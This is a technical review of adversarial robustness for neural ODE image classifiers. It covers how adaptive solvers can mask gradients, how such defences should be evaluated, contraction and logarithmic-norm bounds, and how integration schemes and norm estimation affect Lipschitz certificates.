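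| Ordinary neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

The 71.20% figure alone should have aroused suspicion, because *Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) reports 56.61% under 20-step PGD for the same large architecture with TRADES. The apparent robustness clearly depended on the solver. The skew-symmetric block also looked robust with two other adaptive methods, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, but no fixed-step model kept any accuracy, with or without skew-symmetric weights.

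At each step, DOPRI5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the next state and divides their difference by a tolerance scaled to the size of the state. If the result, err, is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the step and tries a shorter one. The new step length is the old one times roughly (1/err)^(1/5), with a safety factor and limits on how fast the length may change.

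The error depends on the state, so the step positions depend on the image. In the ordinary neural ODE with tolerance 0.1, the solver's first step ended at t = 0.262 after one iteration of PGD, at 0.253 after 100 and at 0.244 after 1,000. With tolerance 0.001, the attack eventually made the solver insert an extra step at 0.981. PGD thus uses a gradient computed for one sequence of steps, but the altered image passes through a slightly different one. The gradient leaves out this effect if the code treats the step positions as constants, and even if the code differentiates through them, it still misses the jump in the output when the solver adds or rejects a step.

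The link between adaptive solvers and apparent robustness is solid, but the evidence for the details of this mechanism is weaker. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to large tolerances, which they argue disturb the steps more. Yet tightening the tolerance a hundredfold lowered the 20-step figure only from 71.20% to 63.87%, and the other two adaptive solvers showed no consistent trend. A larger tolerance also did not always move the steps further. One step position moved by 0.038 at a tolerance of 0.01, compared with 0.018 at 0.1. Training a separate model for each solver also changes the weights, not just the gradients. A cleaner test would keep the weights of the DOPRI5 model, compute the attack on a copy with fixed steps, and try the resulting images on the original.

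CW succeeded even though it also computes gradients through the adaptive solver, so the solver had not destroyed the useful gradient information. Huang and colleagues attribute CW's success to its loss function, which uses the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gradient of this gap doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident, whereas the gradient of PGD's cross-entropy loss does. Whatever the exact reason for CW's success, PGD's failure depended on the loss as well as on the solver.

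*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead credits adaptive steps with real robustness, arguing that the solver shortens its step when its two estimates differ, which limits the error that adversarial noise can cause. For SONet and SOBlock, the CW and SPSA results contradict this. The paper also confuses the solver's numerical error with the error caused by perturbing the input. An accurate solver stays close to the true solution for the input it receives, so if that solution amplifies a perturbation, the solver will reproduce the amplification.

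### What this means for the stability theorem

The proof of the SONet theorem has gaps, but none of these results is a counterexample to the theorem, because the networks in the experiments didn't satisfy its assumptions. The theorem requires damping, γ > 0, but the experiments set γ = 0. A diagram in the published version of *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also shows group normalisation inside the ODE block, which rescales features by their own mean and spread and does not appear in the equation that the theorem covers. In SOBlock, the nine ordinary layers after the first block could amplify a perturbation by any amount even if that block never did.

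The 0% results with fixed steps are even weaker evidence against the theorem, because a step of size 1 may be too long for the discrete network to be stable.

The theorem guarantees that a stable radius exists but doesn't give its size. If the radius were a millionth of a brightness level, the theorem could be true and every image could still have an adversarial example within 0.031. The theorem therefore implies no particular accuracy under attack, so the experiments can't refute it, and the high PGD scores couldn't have confirmed it. The experiments do undermine the same paper's practical claim that a good ODE solver for the skew-symmetric system is enough to make a network robust.

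### TisODE and implicit Euler steps

Some robustness claims for neural ODEs do not depend on an adaptive solver. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) used a fixed Euler step of 0.1 and compared their networks with convolutional networks that had about the same number of parameters. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a PGD attack with radius 5/255 reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 14.0% and the neural ODE's to 27.2%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 11.2% and 12.3%.

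Their explanation is that trajectories of a differential equation never cross, so the trajectory of a perturbed input stays between its neighbours. This is true in one dimension, but the neighbours can move apart. The distance between two trajectories of dx/dt = 5x, for example, grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 by time 1. In two or more dimensions, trajectories can pass around one another, so they don't confine each other.

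To strengthen the effect, Yan and colleagues proposed TisODE, the time-invariant steady neural ODE. It removes the explicit dependence of the equation on time and adds a term to the training loss,

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖∫ |f(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, with the integral from T to 2T,

where zᵢ is the trajectory of training image i and f is the right-hand side of the equation. The term is small if the state has nearly stopped moving by the time T at which the network reads it off. Suppose that a perturbation shifts the starting state along its own trajectory, to the point z(T′). Because the equation doesn't depend on time, the output becomes z(T + T′) instead of z(T), and the integral bounds the difference. An attacker, however, can perturb the state in any direction, and a trajectory is a single curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. The loss also covers only the training images. So TisODE comes with no certificate.

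TisODE was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural ODE on SVHN (28.2% against 27.2%) and the ImageNet subset (14.5% against 12.3%). The gain was much larger when Yan and colleagues trained on MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-sized step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Under PGD with radius 0.3, TisODE then scored 78.9% and the ordinary neural ODE 12.3%. This result needed a gradient-free check, because FGSM training can teach a network to resist only FGSM. The convolutional network in the same comparison scored 98.4% against FGSM and 5.3% against PGD at the same radius. Huang and colleagues later described TisODE as weak under PGD.

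Li and colleagues changed the integration scheme instead. An ordinary residual layer computes x_next = x + f(x), while the implicit Euler method requires x_next = x + f(x_next). Because x_next appears on both sides, their layer starts from the ordinary output and takes K gradient steps to reduce ‖x_next − x − f(x_next)‖². With J as the Jacobian of f, the ordinary layer does not amplify small differences if ‖I + J‖ ≤ 1. An exact implicit layer does not amplify them if the smallest singular value of I − J is at least 1. The first condition implies the second, but a nonzero skew-symmetric J satisfies only the second.

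But Li and colleagues took a single gradient step in most of their experiments, which does not solve the implicit equation, and their training did not force J to meet the condition. They acknowledge that ordinary training therefore does not keep the network stable under strong attacks. With TRADES training on the large architecture, the implicit layer raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.50% to 58.06%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because doubling the evaluations by sharing weights between layers gave almost no benefit in a smaller test.

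Their attacks leave some doubt about the network's robustness. The large network kept 66.25% accuracy under CW, more than under PGD, so CW was a weak check here. The black-box test used only FGSM images made on another network. *IM-BERT* (2025) later applied the method to a language model, but only to some of its connections, to limit computation.

### Testing an ODE-based defence

A defence that contains a differential equation can also mislead evaluators who do use a black-box check. SODEF, a neural ODE defence trained with Lyapunov-type losses, appeared to raise the accuracy of a TRADES classifier from 53.69% to 57.76% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) found that, on images crafted against the TRADES classifier alone, the combined model was less robust than that classifier. An earlier transfer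 test had missed this because AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one, so more than half of the test images were unchanged.

Such cases suggest that tests of the next defence should let the attacker work with fixed steps. If the deployed network doesn't use them, the attacker can attack a fixed-step copy with the same weights and try the resulting inputs on the real network. Any report of a result should give the solver and step size, because *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) found that robust accuracy on MNIST varied even among fourth-order Runge-Kutta methods with different coefficients. Solver dependence is the greatest concern for defences that deliberately change the solver between training and use. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) lists one from 2022 that relies on different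 tolerances. That paper's survey of earlier work also credits the stabilised skew-symmetric design with non-trivial robustness, which fits the design's PGD scores but not its CW scores.

Besides PGD, an evaluation should also include at least one attack with a margin-based loss and one that uses no gradients. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, a rule that would have given SOBlock 0% immediately. Accuracy should level off as the number of attack steps increases and fall towards zero as the allowed perturbation grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), a study of network architectures, checked for masking with FGSM, PGD at several radii and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

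Transferred attacks take less computation than direct ones but are less informative. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) compared direct attacks on its regularised MNIST networks with images crafted against unregularised networks. At the largest radius, accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD and 89.3% on the transferred images. The paper concludes that its method does not mask gradients. A direct attack should be the stronger of the two if gradients are not masked, but this result rules out only masking severe enough to make it weaker than a transferred attack that is already rather weak. A gradient-free attack on the regularised network would be a harder test.

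Sensitivity measurements can help find weak points. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) measures the largest exponential rate at which the flow stretches an infinitesimal perturbation between the input and time T, and trains the network to keep this rate low. The measure is local and first-order, so a low value at an image doesn't rule out an adversarial example some distance away. Only a certificate can rule one out, and for an ODE-based network the certificate has to account for the solver's steps.

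## Contraction: when two nearby inputs stay close

To get a robustness bound that holds for every pair of inputs to a differential equation, one can work out how fast the distance between two trajectories can grow.

### The symmetric part of the Jacobian

Let x(t) and y(t) be two solutions of dx/dt = f(x), and let v = x − y. Recall that the squared distance ‖v‖² changes at the rate 2vᵀ(f(x) − f(y)), to which only the symmetric part of the Jacobian J contributes. Adding up the changes of f along the straight line from y to x gives

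f(x) − f(y) = ∫ J(y + sv)v ds, with the integral from s = 0 to s = 1,

so the rate is an average of 2vᵀSv along that line, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ). If no eigenvalue of S exceeds λ at any state, then vᵀSv ≤ λ‖v‖², and so

d/dt ‖v‖² ≤ 2λ‖v‖².

It follows that e^(−2λt)‖v‖² never increases, which gives ‖v(t)‖ ≤ e^(λt)‖v(0)‖.

The largest eigenvalue of S is the Euclidean case of the logarithmic norm. For a general norm, the logarithmic norm of a matrix M is

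μ(M) = lim (‖I + hM‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

the fastest rate at which the linear flow of M can stretch a vector in the first instant. Unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative. For M = −I, for example, ‖M‖ = 1 would allow distances to grow by a factor of e per unit of time, while μ(M) = −1 correctly shows that they shrink by that factor.

Meunier and colleagues prove a two-sided version for fields that change with depth. If the eigenvalues of S lie between a(t) and b(t) at time t, the final distance between two inputs is at least exp(∫a dt) and at most exp(∫b dt) times their initial distance. Under the upper bound, contraction in some layers can offset expansion in others. The lower bound limits how much the flow can shrink the difference between two inputs.

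### The antisymmetric layer fails the test

For dy/dt = σ(Ay + b), the Jacobian is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. If A is skew-symmetric, the symmetric part is

S = ½(DA − AD).

The entry of S in row i and column j is ½(dᵢ − dⱼ)aᵢⱼ. S is therefore zero only if every two units with a nonzero weight between them have the same slope, as they do when σ is linear. The diagonal of S is zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless S itself is zero, at least one eigenvalue is positive and some distances grow.

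With A = [0, −1; 1, 0] and slopes 1 and 0.1, S is [0, −0.45; −0.45, 0], and its largest eigenvalue is +0.45. A difference in the direction (1, −1) grows at exactly this rate for an instant but then turns away, so the bound is loose over longer times. In the switching example, the difference grew tenfold in 9.93 units of time, while the bound e^(0.45t) gives a factor of about 87.

Damping makes the flow non-expansive only if it is strong enough. Replacing A by A − γI changes S to [−γ, −0.45; −0.45, −0.1γ], which has no positive eigenvalue once 0.1γ² ≥ 0.45², or γ ≥ 1.42, which is larger than the rotation itself. With γ = 0.01, the flow is non-expansive only if the two slopes are always within about 2% of each other, so the activation would have to be almost linear. With ReLU, one slope can be zero, and then no amount of damping is enough.

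### Why no nonlinear field preserves all distances

Could a cleverer nonlinear field have a skew-symmetric Jacobian at every state? Meunier and colleagues show that it could not. Suppose that F has continuous second derivatives, and write ∂ᵢ for the derivative with respect to the i-th variable. Skew-symmetry means that ∂ⱼF_k = −∂_kFⱼ. Using this rule and swapping the order of differentiation in turn gives

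∂ᵢ∂ⱼF_k = −∂ᵢ∂_kFⱼ = −∂_k∂ᵢFⱼ = ∂_k∂ⱼFᵢ = ∂ⱼ∂_kFᵢ = −∂ⱼ∂ᵢF_k = −∂ᵢ∂ⱼF_k.

Each second derivative equals its own negative, so all of them are zero, and F(x) = Ax + c with A skew-symmetric. (Meunier and colleagues leave out the constant c.)

ReLU networks lack second derivatives, but a different argument covers them. Where two linear pieces of a continuous function meet, they agree on the boundary, so their Jacobians can differ only in how they act across it. The difference between the Jacobians therefore has rank 0 or 1. If both Jacobians are skew-symmetric, so is their difference, and a skew-symmetric matrix has even rank. The difference must then be zero, so the function has no kink at the boundary.

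A nonlinear flow that never increases a distance must therefore decrease some distances.

### Fields that are non-expansive for all weights

The following field combines a nonlinear part that only brings states together with a linear part that rotates them:

F(x) = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b) + Ax.

Here σ is any activation that never decreases, A is skew-symmetric, and W can have any shape. Let φ be a function whose derivative is σ. Because σ never decreases, φ is convex, and so is the sum of φ over the components of Wx + b. By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), so the first term of F moves the state downhill on a convex surface.

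The proof needs no derivatives of σ. Write u = Wx + b and w = Wy + b for two states x and y. The term with A drops out as before, leaving

(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) = −(u − w)ᵀ(σ(u) − σ(w)) ≤ 0,

since each component of σ(u) − σ(w) has the same sign as that of u − w or is zero. The flow therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every W, b and A. Meunier and colleagues state the result for any convex function in place of this sum, and let both the function and A change with time. Haber and Ruthotto's requirement that weights change slowly becomes unnecessary, and ReLU is allowed.

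Taking W = I with the same A and the same slopes as before gives the Jacobian [−1, −1; 1, −0.1]. Its symmetric part is diagonal with entries −1 and −0.1, so the rate is −0.1 instead of +0.45. The rate improves because the activation is applied to Wx + b but not to the rotation Ax, as in Ruseckas's equation.

This guarantee requires the same matrix W on both sides of the activation, which restricts the functions that the network can represent. The flow may also shrink distances too much. If the slopes of σ are at most 1, distances can fall by a factor of up to e^(‖W‖²T), which is about 8,100 for ‖W‖ = 3 and T = 1. Such a network would have a very small Lipschitz constant but also hardly any margin.

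Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if contraction is strict (λ < 0) and the field does not change with time, there is exactly one equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it. The map from time 0 to time 1 brings all points closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. That point must be an equilibrium, because otherwise it would travel round a closed loop in one unit of time and the map would fix every point of the loop, contradicting uniqueness.

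### Contractive Hamiltonian networks

Hamiltonian networks have the same difficulty as the antisymmetric layer. Their equation is dy/dt = R∇H(y), where R is skew-symmetric. If Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy H, the Jacobian is RQ, and its symmetric part, ½(RQ − QR), has the same form as ½(DA − AD).

The contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs of 2022, whose sensitivity is at most e^(−ρT/2), have to give up energy conservation, because all their trajectories end up together. A short calculation shows how much damping contraction can require. Take

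dy/dt = (R − γI)∇H(y),

and suppose that the eigenvalues of Q always lie between c₁ and c₂. Write Q as a multiple of the identity, ½(c₁ + c₂)I, plus a remainder of norm at most ½(c₂ − c₁). The multiple of the identity commutes with R and cancels from RQ − QR, so

λ ≤ ½(c₂ − c₁)‖R‖ − γc₁.

The flow contracts if γ exceeds ‖R‖(c₂ − c₁)/(2c₁). This condition gives no finite bound for the log cosh energy of the earlier networks, because that energy loses its curvature far from the origin and c₁ = 0. Adding the quadratic term ½‖y‖² to the energy makes c₁ positive. With ‖R‖ = ‖K‖ = 1, the curvature then lies between 1 and 2, so the flow contracts for any γ above 0.5.

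### Searching for the worst slopes

Guglielmi and colleagues keep the original equation dy/dt = σ(Ay + b) and compute how fast distances can grow in it. If the slopes of σ lie between m > 0 and 1, the rate is at most

δ* = max μ(DA), over all diagonal D with entries between m and 1.

δ* is hard to predict from the matrix A alone. For A = [−2, 1; 2, −3], the linear flow contracts at the rate −0.92, and the network remains non-expansive as long as the slopes stay above 0.20. In another example, a 3 × 3 matrix with a linear rate of −0.21, the slopes must stay above 0.80.

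The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum lies at a corner of the allowed range, where each slope is either m or 1. With 64 units there are 2⁶⁴ corners, too many to check, so Guglielmi and colleagues follow the gradient towards the maximum instead. If x is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, increasing the slope dᵢ changes that eigenvalue at the rate xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ. The algorithm raises dᵢ if this rate is positive and lowers it if the rate is negative, until the slope reaches an end of its range. For weights that change with time, it repeats the calculation at successive times and integrates the maximum eigenvalues. In a 3 × 3 example up to T = 2, the resulting bound on the growth factor was 0.87 for m = 0.5, 2.61 for m = 0.1 and 3.48 for m = 0.01.

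This kind of search can stop at a local maximum. In one of their examples with m = 0.2, three different local maxima give rates of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. A search that ended at the last one would underestimate δ*, and a certificate based on it would claim too large a radius, as happens when the power method stops early. A cruder bound avoids the search altogether. Splitting D into ½(1 + m)I and a remainder of norm at most ½(1 − m) gives

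μ(DA) ≤ ½(1 + m)μ(A) + ½(1 − m)‖A‖.

For the rotation with m = 0.1, this is exactly 0.45. For the example with three local maxima, it gives 1.76, a safe overestimate of the true value of 1.14.

Even the exact δ* can overstate the growth. The bound is sharp only if some trajectory meets the worst slopes at every moment and the difference also keeps pointing in the worst direction. Guglielmi and colleagues call their bound sharp if the first condition holds, but when the slopes of the rotation stay at 1 and 0.1, the difference stays on its ellipse while e^(0.45T) increases without limit.

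### Changing the weights to meet a target

Once researchers know the worst rate, they can lower it by adjusting A. Guglielmi and colleagues subtract a multiple of the identity from A after every training step, just enough to make the flow non-expansive. They tested this on MNIST with a small network consisting of a linear layer from 784 pixels to 64 features, a neural ODE up to T = 1, and a linear layer to ten scores. The activation was a smoothed leaky ReLU with a smallest slope of 0.1. The shift reduced accuracy on clean images from 97.1% to 96.8%, but raised it from 34.3% to 57.7% under FGSM with radius 0.06.

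The same comparison includes a network labelled "antisymmetric", which scored 93.2% on clean images and 35.7% under that attack. Its equation is dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), and its Jacobian −AᵀDA is symmetric. It is the convex-gradient flow described above without the rotation, so its scores are not evidence about skew-symmetric weights.

A uniform shift changes every direction, including those that were already contracting. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* instead looks for the smallest matrix Δ, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that brings the worst rate of A + Δ down to a target δ. The target may be positive, since requiring contraction can reduce accuracy. For a fixed size of Δ, an inner loop changes its direction to reduce the eigenvalues that exceed δ. An outer loop then adjusts the size until no eigenvalue exceeds δ. The problem is not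 convex, so the algorithm may not find the smallest Δ.

The researchers first trained an ordinary network, then changed A, froze it, and retrained the other layers. This doubled the training time. Computing Δ took seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 one. For the colour images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they replaced the first linear layer with three convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under FGSM at the stated radius.

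| Data | FGSM radius | Ordinary neural ODE | Minimal change to A | Shift of A | Convex-gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 97.7% / 14.3% | 97.7% / 61.9% | 91.0% / 56.2% | 90.2% / 55.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 88.2% / 18.0% | 88.4% / 50.5% | 84.0% / 52.2% | 83.3% / 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 74.6% / 37.5% | 76.2% / 51.5% | 75.1% / 47.9% | 75.2% / 46.0% |
| SVHN | 0.010 | 91.7% / 36.0% | 92.2% / 59.7% | 91.6% / 55.6% | 90.7% / 55.3% |

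All three stabilised designs did far better under attack than the ordinary neural ODE. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the plain shift beat the minimal change at this radius, though a variant that altered only the diagonal of A did best, with 57.6%. The shift and the convex-gradient flow lowered clean accuracy by about seven points on MNIST but did not lower it on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the neural ODE was the only nonlinear part of the MNIST network before the final softmax, whereas the CIFAR-10 network's convolutional layers could compensate for a restricted ODE.

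The attacks were weak, however. FGSM and its Euclidean counterpart FGM each take a single step, and the TisODE experiments had shown that a network can resist FGSM and still fail under PGD. The CIFAR-10 radius was also small, at 0.005, or about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the SONet tests.

The way the researchers chose δ also favoured their method. They used cross-validation to select a separate value for each attack size, so the two figures in a cell of the "minimal change" column may come from different networks. A deployed network has to use one δ for all attacks.

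The method gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, provided the search has found the true worst slopes. For the MNIST network, this bound is e^δ times the norm of the first layer, because the researchers fixed the norm of the last layer at 1. But they left the first layer's norm at its value from ordinary training and reported no certified accuracy.

### The choice of norm

Everything so far has used Euclidean distance, but a flow that expands in one norm may contract in another, such as the weighted distance √(vᵀPv), where v is the difference between two states and P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. This weighted distance grows at a rate of at most λ if PJ + JᵀP − 2λP has no positive eigenvalue at any state. Converting the bound back to Euclidean distance multiplies it by the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

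For the rotation with slopes fixed at 1 and 0.1, the diagonal matrix P with entries 0.1 and 1 gives a rate of exactly zero. Exchanging the slopes requires exchanging the entries of P. A proof for the network needs one P that works for all slopes, and no such P exists for the undamped rotation. A single P with λ = 0 would limit the total growth of the difference to a fixed factor, but in the switching example the difference grows without limit, even with damping of 0.01.

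The maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest component, is more useful here. Its logarithmic norm is

μ(M) = max over i of (Mᵢᵢ + Σ|Mᵢⱼ|), with the sum over j ≠ i.

In DA, the slope dᵢ multiplies the whole of row i, so it cannot change the sign of that row's total. Suppose every diagonal entry of A is negative and its absolute value is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Then the flow is non-expansive in the maximum norm for every monotone activation, so there is no need to search for the worst slopes. For the damped rotation, γ = 1 is enough even with ReLU, for which no γ works in Euclidean distance. The maximum norm also fits attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

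The corresponding formula for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, uses columns instead of rows. It suits equations of the form dz/dt = Aσ(z) + c, where the slopes of σ multiply the columns of A.

In wide layers, the condition on the rows becomes severe. If 64 units have skew-symmetric weights of ±0.1 between every pair, each diagonal entry has to be −6.3 or lower. When all the slopes equal 1, such a layer shrinks all Euclidean distances by a factor of more than 500 by T = 1, and the margin shrinks along with them.

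## From differential equation to layers: step sizes and integration schemes

A proof about a differential equation applies to a finite network only if each layer preserves the property the proof establishes. The forward Euler step, which gives the ordinary residual layer, often fails to do so. The simplest example is the flow dx/dt = Ax with A skew-symmetric, which preserves the distance between any two solutions, although its Euler step does not.

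### How forward Euler loses stability

The nonzero eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs ±iω, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the exact flow rotates the state at ω radians per unit of time. A forward Euler step instead multiplies the state by 1 + ihω, which has absolute value √(1 + h²ω²). The step follows the tangent to a circle, so it ends outside the circle. With ω = 1, ten layers multiply lengths by 1.05 if h = 0.1 and by 32 if h = 1.

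Haber and Ruthotto used ten layers and h = 0.1 in their rotation example, so the growth was hard to see. Their criterion for a stable Euler step is |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian. An undamped rotation has eigenvalues ±iω, so it fails this criterion for every step size h > 0. Shorter steps only slow the growth. Over a fixed time T, the growth factor is about exp(hω²T/2), so doubling the number of layers halves the exponent.

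Damping can compensate. If the eigenvalue is −γ + iω, the squared factor per step is

(1 − hγ)² + h²ω² = 1 − 2hγ + h²(γ² + ω²),

which is at most 1 if h ≤ 2γ/(γ² + ω²). For γ = 0.01 and ω = 1 the limit is about 0.02, so a network needs 50 layers to cover one unit of time. At h = 0.1, γ has to be at least 0.05. And once hω exceeds 1, no amount of damping helps, because the damping term itself overshoots.

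A similar calculation works for nonlinear fields. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant ℓ and contracts at rate c, meaning that (x − y)ᵀ(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −c‖x − y‖² for all pairs. Expanding the square shows that an Euler step multiplies distances by at most

√(1 − 2hc + h²ℓ²),

so it is non-expansive if h ≤ 2c/ℓ². For a flow that is merely non-expansive, c = 0 and the formula permits no step at all. Such a flow needs either a different integration scheme or more structure in f.

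### Schemes that preserve rotations

Meunier and colleagues discretize their non-expansive flow, dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b) + Ax, by splitting each layer into one step for the convex part, −Wᵀσ(Wx + b), and another for the rotation, Ax. If neither step increases the distance between points, their composition doesn't either, so each part can use its own integration scheme.

For the rotation, the midpoint rule evaluates A halfway between the old state and the new one:

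x_next = x + hA(x + x_next)/2.

To see that it preserves length, write m for the midpoint ½(x + x_next). Then ‖x_next‖² − ‖x‖² = (x_next − x)ᵀ(x_next + x) = 2h(Am)ᵀm, which is zero because A is skew-symmetric. Solving for x_next with h = 1 gives

x_next = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

This matrix is the Cayley transform of A/2. The inverse always exists, since the eigenvalues of I − A/2 have real part 1.

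The alternative is the exact solution, x_next = e^(hA)x. The transpose of e^(hA) is e^(−hA), which is also its inverse, so this matrix is orthogonal too. Both constructions let training adjust A freely and give a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth.

Implicit Euler, x_next = x + hAx_next, behaves differently. Meunier and colleagues state that it increases the norm, but it does the opposite. Rearranging gives x = x_next − hAx_next, and in the squared length of the right-hand side the cross term vanishes, leaving

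‖x‖² = ‖x_next‖² + h²‖Ax_next‖².

An implicit Euler step of size h scales the length of the state's component in each rotating plane by 1/√(1 + h²ω²), where ω is the plane's rotation rate, so the new state is never longer than the old one. Since the step is linear, the same holds for the difference between two states. Implicit Euler would therefore support a robustness certificate, but it would also shrink the margin, especially for features in fast-rotating planes.

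For A = [0, −1; 1, 0] and h = 1, the four schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Length after one layer | Length after ten layers | Rotation per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1.41 | 32 | 45° |
| Implicit Euler | 0.71 | 0.03 | 45° |
| Midpoint (Cayley) | 1 | 1 | 53.1° |
| Exact flow (exponential) | 1 | 1 | 57.3° |

The midpoint rule gets the rotation angle slightly wrong, but this hardly matters in a network that learns A. A Cayley layer rotates a plane by 2·arctan(hω/2), so the angle never reaches 180°. Neither construction can produce a reflection, because both matrices have determinant 1.

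### The convex potential layer

Forward Euler is safe for the convex part if the step is short enough. Consider the layer

x_next = x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b),

where the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, as they do for ReLU and tanh. Take two inputs x and y, let v = x − y, and let s = σ(Wx + b) − σ(Wy + b). The squared distance after the layer is

‖v − hWᵀs‖² = ‖v‖² − 2h(Wv)ᵀs + h²‖Wᵀs‖².

Each component of s equals the matching component of Wv times a number between 0 and 1. Its square is therefore at most the product of the two components, and adding up gives ‖s‖² ≤ (Wv)ᵀs. Also, ‖Wᵀs‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖s‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. So

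‖v − hWᵀs‖² ≤ ‖v‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖²,

and the distance cannot grow as long as h ≤ 2/‖W‖². Ehrhardt and colleagues prove the same limit for any convex function whose gradient has a known Lipschitz constant, using a result from convex analysis, the Baillon-Haddad theorem, in place of the argument about components.

Meunier and colleagues take the longest step allowed and call the result the convex potential layer:

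x_next = x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

For example, let W = [1, 1; 0, 1], b = 0 and σ = ReLU. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 2.618 and 0.382, so ‖W‖² = 2.618 and h = 0.764. The layer sends (1, 0) to (0.236, −0.764) and (0, 1) to (−0.764, −0.528), which reduces the distance between them from 1.41 to 1.03. When both units are active, the layer multiplies one direction by −1 and the perpendicular one by 0.71. The factors are −0.53 and 1 when only the first unit is active, and 0.24 and 1 when only the second is. Inputs that activate neither unit pass through unchanged.

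The longest step is chosen because, when the units are active, it multiplies the input's component along the direction that W stretches most by −1, which reverses the component but keeps its length. Half that step would erase the component. If W is a single row and b = 0, a ReLU layer with the longest step reflects every input on one side of a plane across that plane and leaves the other inputs unchanged, so every input keeps its length.

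Meunier and colleagues used only the convex step in their experiments, without the rotation. They claim in an appendix that linear layers of this kind, with σ(u) = u, cannot produce every linear map with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers are used. This is wrong. Any such map has the form UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, and a W with one row gives a reflection. A layer with WᵀW = I − Σ and h = 1, which is within the limit, gives Σ. Two layers can produce any rotation of a plane, for example. Omitting the skew-symmetric part therefore requires some extra depth, but the layers can still produce every linear map with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The paper leaves open which nonlinear 1-Lipschitz functions they can approximate.

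An implicit step removes the limit on h. If x_next = x − h∇f(x_next) for a convex function f, two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs. This follows from the same expansion as for implicit Euler above, except that the cross term is non-negative instead of zero. But each layer has to solve a minimisation problem for every input, and Meunier and colleagues found the training time prohibitive and the early results uncompetitive.

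They also tried ignoring the step-size limit. Raising a fixed step from 0.01 to 1 increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.5% to 85.1%, but the network then had no known Lipschitz constant, so they could not certify its robustness.

### Estimating the norm

The step limit is only as accurate as the value of ‖W‖. Computing this Euclidean norm is an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Meunier and colleagues describe it as NP-hard, but that is true of some other matrix norms, not this one. The computation is difficult because the matrix is large. A convolution that keeps 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns.

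Power iteration avoids building this matrix. It starts from a vector u, then repeatedly replaces u by WᵀWu and rescales it to length 1. Each round increases the component of u along the direction W stretches most, relative to the other components, so ‖Wu‖² approaches ‖W‖². The weights change little between training updates, so Meunier and colleagues keep u and run a single round per update. After training, they need to run 100 rounds per layer only once.

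Ehrhardt and colleagues instead fix the total time T of a block and use the estimate to choose the smallest number of steps n for which T/n is within the limit. With T = 1 and ‖W‖ = 3, for example, the limit is 2/9 and the block needs five steps. If the weights grow during training, the block becomes deeper.

The estimate ‖Wu‖² never exceeds ‖W‖², so an inaccurate estimate makes the step too long. The table shows this for the 2 × 2 example, starting from u = (1, 0). The last column is the product of the constants for 30 such layers.

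| Rounds | Estimate of ‖W‖² | Step h | Lipschitz constant of the layer | Bound for 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.094 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.6154 | 0.7647 | 1.002 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 2.61798 | 0.76395 | 1.00004 | 1.001 |
| Exact value | 2.61803 | 0.76393 | 1 | 1 |

An estimate of ‖W‖² that is 4.5% too low therefore invalidates the certificate. With a margin of 0.8, the program would report a radius of 0.57, while the valid bound on L gives only 0.04. In general, an estimate too low by a small fraction ε raises the layer's constant to about 1 + 2ε.

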